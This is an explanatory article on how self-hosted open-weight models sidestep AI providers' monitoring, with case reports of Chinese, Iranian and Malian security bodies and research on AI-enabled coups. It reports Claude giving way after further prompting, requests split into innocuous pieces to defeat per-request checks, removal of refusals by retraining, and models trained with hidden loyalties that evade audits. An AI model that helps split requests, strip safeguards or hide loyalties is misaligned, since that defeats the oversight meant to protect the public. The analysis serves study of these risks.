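# Open-weight and self-hosted AI models as a way around provider monitoring in a seizure of power

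## What does an AI provider see across requests, and what is lost when a model runs elsewhere?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Most people instead use AI through a provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs the model on servers it owns or rents. The provider can read what users send and what the model answers, decline some requests, and look for misuse across many customers at once. No provider can do this when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine. This matters for fraud, hacking and much else, but it matters in a particular way for attempts to seize political power, because much of the work in such an attempt would probably look ordinary to anyone who saw it a piece at a time.

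### What a model is, and who holds it

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that fix how strongly each unit in a network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to produce an answer, which is called inference, costs far less. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do it without asking the developer.

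The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else normally uses the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests. Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can query to releases that include weights, training data and code with no restriction on use. The press often calls any downloadable model "open source", but most developers of these models publish only the weights, which are enough for private use.

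A power grab is an illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of political power, such as a coup by military officers, a takeover of the state by a private group, or a self-coup, in which someone already in office removes the limits on that office. All of these have needed many people, including soldiers, police to make arrests, clerks to keep lists, and engineers to run or shut down the telephones. Any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. An AI system that does some of the work reduces the number of people whose cooperation the leaders need. The size of the reduction depends on the task. A language model can't replace a regiment, so AI is more likely to take over desk work first. If a plotter gives the clerks' work to a commercial AI service, the clerks can no longer report it, but the provider becomes a possible witness.

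### What a provider can do, step by step

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's sequence of safeguards for its Claude models, which begins in training. Claude learns to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to write malicious code or produce fraudulent content. A model needs only the current conversation to refuse, not a stored log, and the disposition to refuse is part of the weights and is copied with them.

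Classifiers are separate models that read traffic as it passes, each looking for one kind of violation. Anthropic runs several at once, most of them versions of Claude. When one detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, for instance, the system can add instructions that steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. Such a classifier needs the text of only one exchange and can then discard it. It runs on the provider's servers and isn't part of the model's weights, so it is lost when the model runs elsewhere. Classifiers also make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

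Both of these checks would miss a plan spread across separate requests. Suppose some teachers are planning a surprise retirement party for a colleague. One asks an AI service for a recipe that feeds forty, another for a polite note to the caretaker about the school hall on Friday evening, a third for a three-minute speech about a career in chemistry teaching, and the deputy head for a believable reason to ask someone to come back to school at six. None of the requests mentions a surprise party, so a checker that reads each one and then forgets it will not find the plan. Someone who had all four requests and a reason to connect them, such as the same hall and the same Friday, would quickly guess. The guess could still be wrong, since a hall and food for forty would also suit a wedding, and only the pretext suggests a surprise. But no one can make the guess unless somebody has kept the requests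 and something links them. A political project can likewise be split into ordinary requests, since ministries draft decrees, sort staff lists and summarise the news every day.

Cross-session detection looks for such patterns across several sessions or accounts. One method Anthropic uses is hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. The company applies it to computer-use features and potential cyber misuse, and says it helps to spot behaviour that "might appear violative only in aggregate", such as automated influence operations.

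Unlike the earlier steps, this one requires stored prompts and responses, with records linking them to accounts. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier output. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, requires 30 days of retention for the company's most capable models, even for organisations that had previously arranged to have nothing kept. Anthropic says that classifiers can detect some misuse, including state-sponsored espionage, only by examining many requests together.

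Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since it was defending a rule that many customers in regulated industries found hard to live with. OpenAI had the opposite interest but made the same technical point. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its announcement meant to reassure customers who want nothing kept, says that potentially harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and that OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction by itself. The two companies' agreement is better evidence of what detection requires than either statement alone, but neither document gives a figure for how often analysis across interactions catches what single-request checks miss.

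Reviewing conversations together can also show that flagged ones are harmless. Anthropic found that a classifier for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons had flagged some conversations that were only about current events in the Middle East. Hierarchical summarisation correctly identified them as harmless after reviewing several as a group. A provider that can only judge conversations one at a time has to accept either more false alarms or more missed threats.

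By default, no one at Anthropic can read a retained conversation, but a small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Investigators also use information that no single chat contains. Anthropic compares signs such as sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical use, checks them against outside reports, and monitors social media and hacker forums. Human investigation therefore draws on the provider's stored text, its account records, and sources unrelated to the model.

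Closing an account requires the least information. The provider needs some record of who the customer is and a service that checks that record before it answers. A ban applies to an account, though, and the person behind it may have others. Providers try to block fraudulent sign-ups, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies its software to the provider, and used it for roughly three weeks.

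The last step is to alert people outside the company. The same document covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and its seven areas of harm include influence operations and surveillance. In it, Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity in each case and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so the company decides when to share. In a power grab this may be the most valuable step, because a banned user can keep plotting, whereas a warning to the right court, legislature or newspaper might stop the plan. It is also the step that most clearly fails if the authorities who receive the warning are the ones planning the seizure.

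### Who holds the logs

The company that develops a model is often not the one that operates the service. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud, and customers' prompts and completions there are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft filters content in real time, searches for recurring patterns of abuse, has authorised employees review flagged samples, and can limit or suspend a customer's access. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, has a similar arrangement. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, any prompts and outputs that the service retains stay with AWS and are not shared with the models' developers, who also have no access to the accounts in which their models run. When a customer buys access through a reseller, abuse can therefore still be detected across sessions, but by the reseller instead of the developer, and neither firm sees the customer's dealings with the other.

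One party can also store the logs while another searches them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design, due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026, that keeps the stored text in the customer's own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of it. Because the alerts go to the customer, the design suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it would do much less if the customer's own leaders were misusing the model.

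For arrangements with no provider in them, the answer follows from who controls the machines.

| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Which safeguards survive |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The provider | All of them |
| Direct API | The provider by default; the customer, or nobody, where the provider has granted an exemption | All by default. Under an exemption, refusal, single-request classifiers and bans remain, while cross-session analysis weakens or stops |
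| API through a cloud reseller | The cloud company, as a rule | Refusal, plus the cloud company's own filters, pattern detection, human review and suspension |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | The customer | Refusal, along with any filter that the customer cannot switch off; beyond that, whatever the contract secures |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The user; the firm that rents out the hardware has account and billing records | Refusal, until someone removes it; the hardware firm can close the account |
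| Open-weight model on owned machines | The user | Refusal, until someone removes it |
| Model built in-house | The organisation that built it | Only what the organisation imposes on itself |

Whether a provider can monitor a model's use depends on where inference happens and who runs the machine. A company that serves an open-weight model through an API can keep logs, run classifiers and close accounts like any other provider. A closed model on a customer's premises may be as hidden from its developer as a downloaded open-weight model. In-house systems are the extreme case, and they include the unreleased models that AI companies use themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and officials have limited knowledge of how the most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and used, particularly when the systems are deployed only inside the companies.

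### Three losses

People often say that developers "lose control" of a model when they release its weights. This can mean that the developer can no longer see how the model is used, that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, or that the developer can no longer cut off access. Any one of these can happen without the others.

When a model runs elsewhere, only the user knows what it is doing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once the weights are released, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Their claim carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company and one of the two organisations behind the framework, builds and releases open models itself. They add that even providers of closed models have only a narrow view of what customers eventually do with the output.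 Private use therefore removes monitoring that was valuable but already incomplete, since a provider can read the text that reaches its servers but cannot see the printed leaflet or the meeting where somebody uses the summary.

Downloading a model does not by itself cause loss of refusal, where the model no longer declines requests, because the trained refusals come with the weights. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user with the weights can disable any external filter and retrain the model to stop refusing, and that thousands of open-weight text models have already been modified for that purpose. Closed models can lose refusals in a milder way when a user finds wording that gets around them (a jailbreak), but the provider still has the logs and can close the account.

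A provider that controls access can withdraw a model or shut out a user. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. The company restored an earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month. Sites that host weights can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated actor can keep a local copy or find one elsewhere.

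With zero data retention on a closed API, the provider loses most of its view across requests, but the model can still refuse them and the provider can still cut off the customer. When a closed model runs on a customer's premises, the provider can't see the requests, and whether it can cut off the customer depends on the contract and on whether the software needs anything further from the developer. When users run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer can neither see the requests nor cut off the users, who can also remove the model's refusals if they make the effort.

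If most steps in a power grab look like ordinary office work, the most serious loss is monitoring across requests, rather than refusals or the ability to cut off access. A model with every refusal intact will help with most of the steps, so removing the refusals helps the plotter only with the openly criminal ones. Monitoring across requests is the only safeguard with a chance of working on the ordinary-looking steps. Cutting off access usually depends on monitoring too, because a provider has no reason to ban a customer it does not suspect. But a provider that learned of a coup from the news could close the new government's accounts without having read any prompts, though it could do nothing about a ministry that had already copied the weights.

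## Have state actors already used local models for such work?

At least one state security service appears to use models that no outside company can see for mass surveillance, and a Chinese police user has claimed that teams in his or her province experimented with open-weight models while monitoring and harassing critics. Both accounts come from American AI companies, which learned of the private systems only because someone involved also used a hosted model, meaning one that a provider runs. Both cases involve routine monitoring and intimidation of opponents rather than a seizure of power. A government trying to entrench itself would need more of this work, so the cases are a better guide to what officials in office can do with such models than to how plotters would behave.

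### A refused plan that went ahead

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account whose user the company associates with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Under the plan, operators would post and amplify hostile comments about her, attack her position on immigration (partly by emailing complaints while posing as foreign residents), stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention to American tariffs, and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

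The model refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. At the end of October the same user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered five of the six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and OpenAI concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Its investigators then searched for the hashtags listed in the report. One, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont", had begun to appear in late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, next to memes on the same themes. A more idiomatic version followed in November.

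Hardly anyone saw the campaign. A YouTube channel that carried its videos opened on 27 October, and a month later none of the videos had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. The true totals may be higher, because OpenAI could count only what was still online. The user reported that the platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. If that is right, the platforms did more to limit the campaign than OpenAI's refusal did.

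The user mostly used the account for paperwork, regularly asking ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's name for a programme of online and offline pressure on critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, there were 300 operators in the user's own province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The teams reportedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, and writing posts and internal documents, and relied mainly on open-weight models run locally. A monthly report listed three systems that teams in the province had experimented with: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, language models from Chinese companies, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

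OpenAI could not confirm the claim about local models. "Experimented" may also mean a trial that nobody followed up, and officials reporting to their superiors have a reason to make their unit sound modern. But OpenAI found support for other claims the user made in the same reports. One described a website styled as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal details of dissidents, and OpenAI had already tied a site with exactly that logo to a Chinese influence network in 2024. Another described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such obituaries were circulating. The user was accurate on these points and was not writing for OpenAI's benefit, so they probably did not invent the local models.

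ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi, but OpenAI does not claim that local models replaced ChatGPT in it. A unit of 300 people can finish a plan by hand, especially one whose six parts the user had already supplied. One Pixiv account that posted the campaign's hashtag labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The cartoons do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models, but they could have come from another company's hosted service.

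The low view counts also understate the wider programme, which didn't depend on popularity. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which received over 300 shares or comments. But the user also described operators filing thousands of abuse reports to get a critic's X account restricted. OpenAI found the account restricted in late November 2025 but could not confirm the cause. Other updates described interrogations inside China and operators who posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident abroad.

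OpenAI found out about the local models because the user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports that mentioned them. Had the user polished the reports on one of the province's own models, OpenAI would have had a single refused plan from mid-October and no sign that anyone had carried it out. The account was also still open two weeks after the refusal. Banning it on the day of the refusal would have been reasonable, but OpenAI would then not have seen the reports.

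### A surveillance platform that outlived the ban

In Mali, a private system operated after the provider had acted. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, built a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. A military junta controls that service, according to the Dominican press report *Anthropic revela uso indebido de su IA en armas, espionaje y vigilancia* (Diario Libre, 2026). Claude did most of the engineering, for which a government would otherwise have had to hire a team of programmers.

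The platform's lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three national mobile operators, which together have roughly 25 million active SIM cards. Other components recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards, flag anyone who uses encryption, infer secret meetings from the data, keep watch lists for particular areas, and match individuals against the national biometric registry. A language model then writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but Anthropic found that the builder had removed the warrant requirement from the dossier component and set the system to keep its data indefinitely.

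That last change is the most relevant to a seizure of power. Where a warrant rule works, somebody has to ask for the order and can object when there isn't one. According to Anthropic's description, Lakana 360 gives the officer the dossier without requiring any legal process. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil-society members, so these groups are the most exposed to such a tool.

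Anthropic banned the account and added detections for similar activity. The platform kept running because it worked entirely on the customer's premises with local models, which Anthropic does not name. Anthropic acknowledges that its enforcement disrupted the design work and "not the deployment of the platform". According to its report, Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers, which fits a deployed system with no connection to Claude. One sentence in the report, which describes the consultant directing Claude to generate dossiers, could be read to mean that Claude wrote them.

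Anthropic could read the engineering sessions, so it was well placed to know what the platform was designed to do and what it was meant to run on. It was less well placed to know how many officers use the platform or whether every feature works on every network. Anthropic's outside sources concern the security services' record of detentions, and press coverage adds little independent support. PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement*, for instance, consists largely of Anthropic's own text in French.

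### Building a system and operating it

Lakana 360 separates building the system from operating it, a division that would suit many governments. Building such a system is demanding because the model has to write a large program, connect it to telephone networks and state registries, and fix what breaks. Operating it is easier because the model mainly has to turn one person's call records into a readable summary, repeatedly. Operation also involves the data that an intelligence service would least want on a foreign company's servers. It therefore makes sense to build with the strongest model available and operate with a weaker one on the premises.

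A provider in this arrangement sees the system only while somebody is building it. A ban before the first working version exists could stop the project or delay it badly. A later ban denies the owner repairs and new features. That may matter over several years as the networks change, but it won't protect anyone immediately.

The same Anthropic report describes two similar weapons cases. In the first, a researcher in China with apparent links to military research institutions used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and at one point changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the software to that model. In the second, a group in northern Yemen was developing guided rockets with Claude's help and had already built an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic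 banned its accounts. The toolkit was ordinary engineering software, not an AI model, but its makers kept it too.

Influence campaigns don't divide as neatly, because there is less to build. The Chinese unit that targeted Takaichi already had staff, fake accounts and a long list of tactics, so ChatGPT could have offered it only some help with planning. The AI company and the social networks also see different stages of the work. Anthropic notes that it may catch an influence operation during preparation, but loses visibility once the operation is live and then depends on open-source research and other companies. Operators can also keep using what they have prepared after they lose the account. Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude to write doctrine manuals, invented personas and target databases, which their staff can go on using with any model or none.

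### Security bodies that used Claude anyway

The same report documents several Chinese and Iranian security bodies, or their contractors, getting around Anthropic's regional block to use Claude. They did so even though Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which suggests that private models were not plainly the better choice.

| Who, according to Anthropic | What they did with Claude | Anthropic's view of the link to the state |
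|---|---|---|
| Two surveillance units in Iran | Built an interface to a shared case-management system and tools for identifying social media users; analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts | High confidence that paramilitary and domestic security bodies were behind them |
| Three Iranian propaganda operations | Wrote campaign plans, doctrine manuals and target databases, and adapted official bulletins into several languages | Ties each to a named state institution |
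| Chinese municipal cyber police, a local state security bureau and a police academy student | Produced daily reports on dissent, guidance naming 10 private citizens for "control", and an internal manual on using AI | Links them to municipal public and state security organs |
| A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence desk | Compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, with notes on exploitable leverage | Believes the desk was aligned with the government |
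| A Chinese "public opinion" service | Turned 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day into briefings for officials, scored by political sensitivity | Medium confidence that it was a contractor with government clients |
| A Chinese operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people in chat groups and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic | Low confidence that it was a contractor for state security |

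Claude was very useful to several of these users. Anthropic says that one office with an AI assistant was producing thousands of religious-affairs investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts. An Iranian organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

Claude's refusals hindered some of the work. The model declined to write a weekly report for the Chinese police on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced the guidance that named 10 citizens. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an actor building malware, but its safeguards worked less well when the work came in small, ordinary-looking pieces. This weakness of single-request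 checks, described earlier, left Claude useful to people it was supposed to turn away.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar use of Google's own hosted model, Gemini. Government-backed hackers from China, Iran and North Korea used it for research, coding and preparing phishing messages. One Chinese group used it, with other AI tools, to compile information on specific people and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google also found people from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia producing political propaganda with Gemini, although it had not seen this material in circulation.

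### Why they didn't use a private model

Model quality explains some of these choices. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the outreach in the local dialect, translated the replies, and played an Arabic-speaking expert to test whether the deception was convincing. A weaker model might have exposed the operator within a few messages. Stronger models are also better at writing complex software, and closed models were ahead of open-weight ones, though the size of the gap depends on the task and the date.

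Model quality explains much less about the choice of Claude for the briefings. Translating foreign articles, scoring them and putting them in an official template is routine work, and the user in OpenAI's case said another part of the Chinese police did nearly the same work with local models. If both accounts are right, one security body used local models for monitoring and documents while others used Claude. A difference in the models' abilities is unlikely to be the whole reason.

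Price is a poor explanation for why a ministry would use hosted models instead of local ones, though it may matter to an individual employee. An institution can buy a server and spread the cost over many users. A police student or a lone consultant would have to ask somebody for the money, whereas a hosted account costs little, and the Iranian malware developer used free ones. Many of the users in these cases seem to have been individuals or small offices using whatever was at hand, so convenience explains much of what looks like an effect of price.

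Hosted services also come with software built around the model. The Chinese briefing service used Claude's built-in environment for running code to produce its documents automatically, and the municipal police used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to extract web pages, query a government database and send reports to supervisors. Someone who downloads a set of weights has to assemble this software themselves.

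The users also seem to have had little fear of Anthropic. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in conversation. One member of the religious-affairs operation disclosed that he or she was an information security officer for the Chinese state. Users needed disguises to reach Claude from a blocked country, so the disguises are weak evidence that anyone worried about what Anthropic would read afterwards. An official who does what the state pays for risks little more than a closed account and some embarrassment when a foreign company notices, and can open another account the next day.

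The officials in these cases probably used hosted models for most routine work because they were convenient and the officials had little fear of being caught, and for difficult engineering and Arabic because the models were better. People plotting against their own government would have more to fear. An officer preparing a coup could go to prison if a provider's warning reached the right people in time, so he would have a much stronger reason to accept a weaker model on a private machine. A leader who already controls the police is closer to the position of the officials in these cases.

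### Criminals and the appeal of hosted models

Criminals are a useful comparison because, unlike police officers, they have reason to fear a provider. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), by the security company Check Point's research arm, reports that cybercrime forum participants at every skill level were interested in self-hosting, citing the absence of moderation and account bans and greater privacy.

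Few seemed satisfied with the results. Forum members estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on performance, with 3 to 12 months of training, and admitted that the models made a lot up without heavy investment. A seller of hacking tools called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive". Check Point also cites a comparison from RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source tool for security research, in which commercial models consistently wrote attack code that would compile, at about three cents per vulnerability, while local models' results were "often broken". Most users who ran into restrictions compared the leniency of different commercial services instead of moving to their own machines.

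Some of this evidence was already old when Check Point published it, since forum users had installed models from 2023. Forums also attract people who need advice, and Check Point Research notes that more capable actors leave far fewer traces there. Its best example is VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware that the company's analysts at first took for several months of work by a team. A single developer had produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI programming tool. The analysts discovered this only because the developer had left planning files exposed. VoidLink is only one case, but its developer was highly competent, had something to hide, and still chose a hosted service.

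Google investigated a criminal product called Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware. It actually ran on several commercial services, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones. The sellers probably advertised the product as self-hosted because buyers wanted that.

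This evidence doesn't carry over directly to governments. An interior ministry can easily spend $50,000, which is a serious investment for a small fraud ring, and it has engineers on salary and can wait a year. Criminals' difficulties show that the quality and convenience of hosted models can outweigh a strong wish for privacy, but not that a state would find self-hosting hard. Better open-weight models have also been released since early 2026.

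### What providers cannot report

All the state cases above are subject to the same selection effect. A provider, however careful, can report an operation only if some part of it used the provider's service.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 security offices use AI. Thirty use only hosted models, 20 use both hosted and local ones, and 50 use only local ones. If providers catch half of the offices that use their hosted models, they will report 25 cases. About ten of those will come from offices that also run a local model, and none from the 50 that use only local models. If 500 offices used only local models instead of 50, the providers would still report 25 cases.

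The Chinese and Iranian cases therefore show only that some security services preferred hosted models despite having an alternative, not that security services generally do. The cases involving local models can't be generalised either, because a provider learns about the local part of a mixed operation only when the user mentions it or asks for help connecting to it, as happened in Mali and with the air-defence software. Nobody outside those offices can say how many of the other users in the table also had a local model they never mentioned.

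The published cases are also a selective sample, because careless people are easier to catch and companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also earn their money from closed models and compete with the Chinese developers whose open-weight models appear in these cases, so they have some interest in reporting that hostile governments use those models. The Mali case is more credible in this respect because it embarrasses Anthropic, which disclosed that its own product had done the engineering for a mass-surveillance system and that its ban had left the system running.

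In the same report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period. One of these customers, whom Anthropic judges likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded data about one individual from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that individual was behaving abnormally. The user believed that Kimi was answering. American companies do not normally see such activity, and none would have known of this request without the alleged forwarding.

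A single case doesn't show how common such use is, and Anthropic has a commercial dispute with Moonshot. The case does suggest a third option besides American services and private machines, since the user relied on a model hosted by a Chinese provider. That provider could in principle have kept logs and looked for misuse, but it's unclear whether it would act against a military user.

Correcting for the selection effect requires evidence that does not depend on a provider's logs, and some exists for the wider activity. In 2023, the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents through fake accounts, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed a large influence network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. These findings support the ChatGPT user's account of the "cyber special operations", but they predate DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, so they can't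 show whether the operations used those models.

Journalists have sometimes found evidence of surveillance products well before AI companies did. In February 2023 the reporting network Forbidden Stories described one such product, based on a vendor's brochure in files leaked from the Colombian military. More than three years later, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform closely matching the brochure, apparently for the same vendor. Similar documents, such as tenders that specify a model on the buyer's premises, invoices for the hardware, or internal manuals, could settle much of the question about local models, as could testimony from the staff who use them. Anthropic's cases indicate that such documents exist in China. One operator used Claude to draft bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at local government clients, and the state security bureau wrote its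 manual for colleagues.

A tender or contract would reveal operations that never touched an American service, which no provider's report can do. Researchers would still have to check it against what the buyer received, because a seller's promise of a self-hosted model can be false, as it was with Xanthorox.

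## Which parts of a seizure of power could a privately run model do?

A privately run model could do much of the office work in a power grab, such as drafting, translation, sorting people into lists and writing propaganda. It would help far less with work that succeeds only if the plotters are ahead of their opponents, because the opponents can download the same model. The plotters would have to get soldiers, legal authority and access to state records some other way.

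### Three ways AI could help someone take over a state

The fullest account of the danger so far is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of very advanced AI. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup, including in an established democracy. According to the paper, the biggest risk comes from leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. The paper focuses on AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyber attacks and other skills useful for seizing power.

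"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could be loyal only to a single leader. Systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that puts them far ahead of everyone else. According to the paper, all three require AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to have given AI important jobs. Downloadable models fall well short of this, mainly because none can do a soldier's work, but they already bear on each factor in a different way.

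### Obedient workers

Soldiers and officials restrain any ruler because they can refuse orders, and Forethought warns that obedient AI would remove this check. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch, and demands that the systems put presidential directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the plan.

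The president in this scenario has to win an argument about how the AI should behave. Forethought expects pressure for government systems to follow the law and ethical norms as well as orders. If the government rents a closed model, the developer takes part in that argument because it trains the model and writes the terms of service. The developer of an open-weight model no longer takes part once the ministry has downloaded it, and the ministry's own technicians decide what instructions the model receives. The ministry's lawyers, the courts and the technicians can still object.

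A downloaded model isn't loyal to a leader in the way Forethought fears, because it follows instructions from whoever is using it. If a minister's office uses one to compile a list of judges to dismiss, a clerk with a login can have the same model summarise the list for a newspaper. The leader therefore needs a few trusted administrators to control who uses the machines, though that is still far fewer people than the clerks who would otherwise have compiled the list by hand.

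### Hidden loyalties

Forethought thinks the person most likely to install a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company. In 2025 this would have been very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent system, because the training takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would see. Forethought expects that obstacle to weaken as AI takes over AI research. A chief executive could then order an AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that, until the army was using some of these models.

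Someone who runs a model for his own purposes doesn't need to give it a hidden loyalty, since he can tell it what to do. A hidden loyalty is useful when the AI works for people who would object, for instance if one faction supplied the assistant that an election commission uses to handle complaints. The faction could tamper with an open-weight model more easily than a closed one, because its own small team could train the model further without anyone at the company that made it knowing. But the faction would then have to get its version adopted, and a little-known assistant in one office has much less reach than a system that half the government already uses.

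Local control may also make a hidden loyalty harder to notice, depending on who has access to the model. Forethought worries that auditors may not get enough access to a model's internals or training data. Published weights partly solve this, because any researcher can study the internals and an inspector can compare a suspect copy with the original. The comparison would show that someone had changed the model but not why, and many organisations adapt models for innocent reasons. Developers also rarely publish their training data. If the office running the private copy refuses to let inspectors in, they can't examine that copy, whereas a provider's staff could examine a model on their own servers.

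Questioning a suspect model is a poor substitute for looking inside it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, to favour a particular person or organisation when certain private conditions were met. An automated auditor then questioned the models. In the setting most favourable to the auditor, it knew whom the loyalty served and that the loyalty made the model give unsafe help. People who read 20 transcripts for each model found the loyal behaviour in 40% of those from the smallest model, 50% from the middle one and 40% from the largest. But 70% of the transcripts from a version of the smallest model without the loyalty training also contained loyal-looking answers, so an auditor who relied on such conversations could easily have accused the wrong model.

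The result may not hold for larger systems, because it rests on only twenty transcripts and small models give strange answers when pushed hard. But it suggests that an election commission couldn't clear a donated assistant by questioning it for an afternoon.

### Exclusive access

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody has exclusive access to it. Forethought says that if everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. People who see open weights as a protection against concentrated power start from the same idea.

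Forethought expects exclusive access to come from inside the leading AI projects. Rising costs may leave only a few such projects, and they already use new models internally for months before release. Employees have worked with versions that have few safety restrictions. As models become more dangerous, companies may withdraw that access from most staff but leave it with a chief executive or senior official, perhaps without any monitoring. A plotter who wants to be far ahead of everyone else therefore needs a position inside an AI company or government project, with access to its in-house models.

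Two sides with the same model are not equally strong. An interior ministry can run thousands of copies day and night and give them tax records to read, while a regional newspaper may have one copy on a single computer and only the information its reporters have collected. A small group that prepares in secret for a year can also gain a temporary advantage, because its opponents could use the same model to prepare a defence but don't yet know they need one.

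### Replacing staff and beating an opponent

Much of the work in a power grab is labour-replacing, meaning that willing staff could do it if the plotters had enough of them. Other work is advantage-dependent, meaning that it helps the plotters only if they do it better than the people trying to stop them. The table sorts the main categories of work by what happens when both sides have the same model.

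| Work | What success takes | If opponents have the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting decrees, letters and reports | A competent draft | The drafts are just as usable |
| Translation | A translation that is accurate enough | No difference |
| Screening staff and monitoring critics | Few enough errors for the purpose | Little difference, though people who expect monitoring may hide more |
| Propaganda | Fluent text in large amounts, and, to change minds, a better case than the other side's | The plotters can produce as much, but opponents can answer faster |
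| Advanced cyber operations | Finding a weakness before the defenders fix it | Defenders can find and fix the same weakness |
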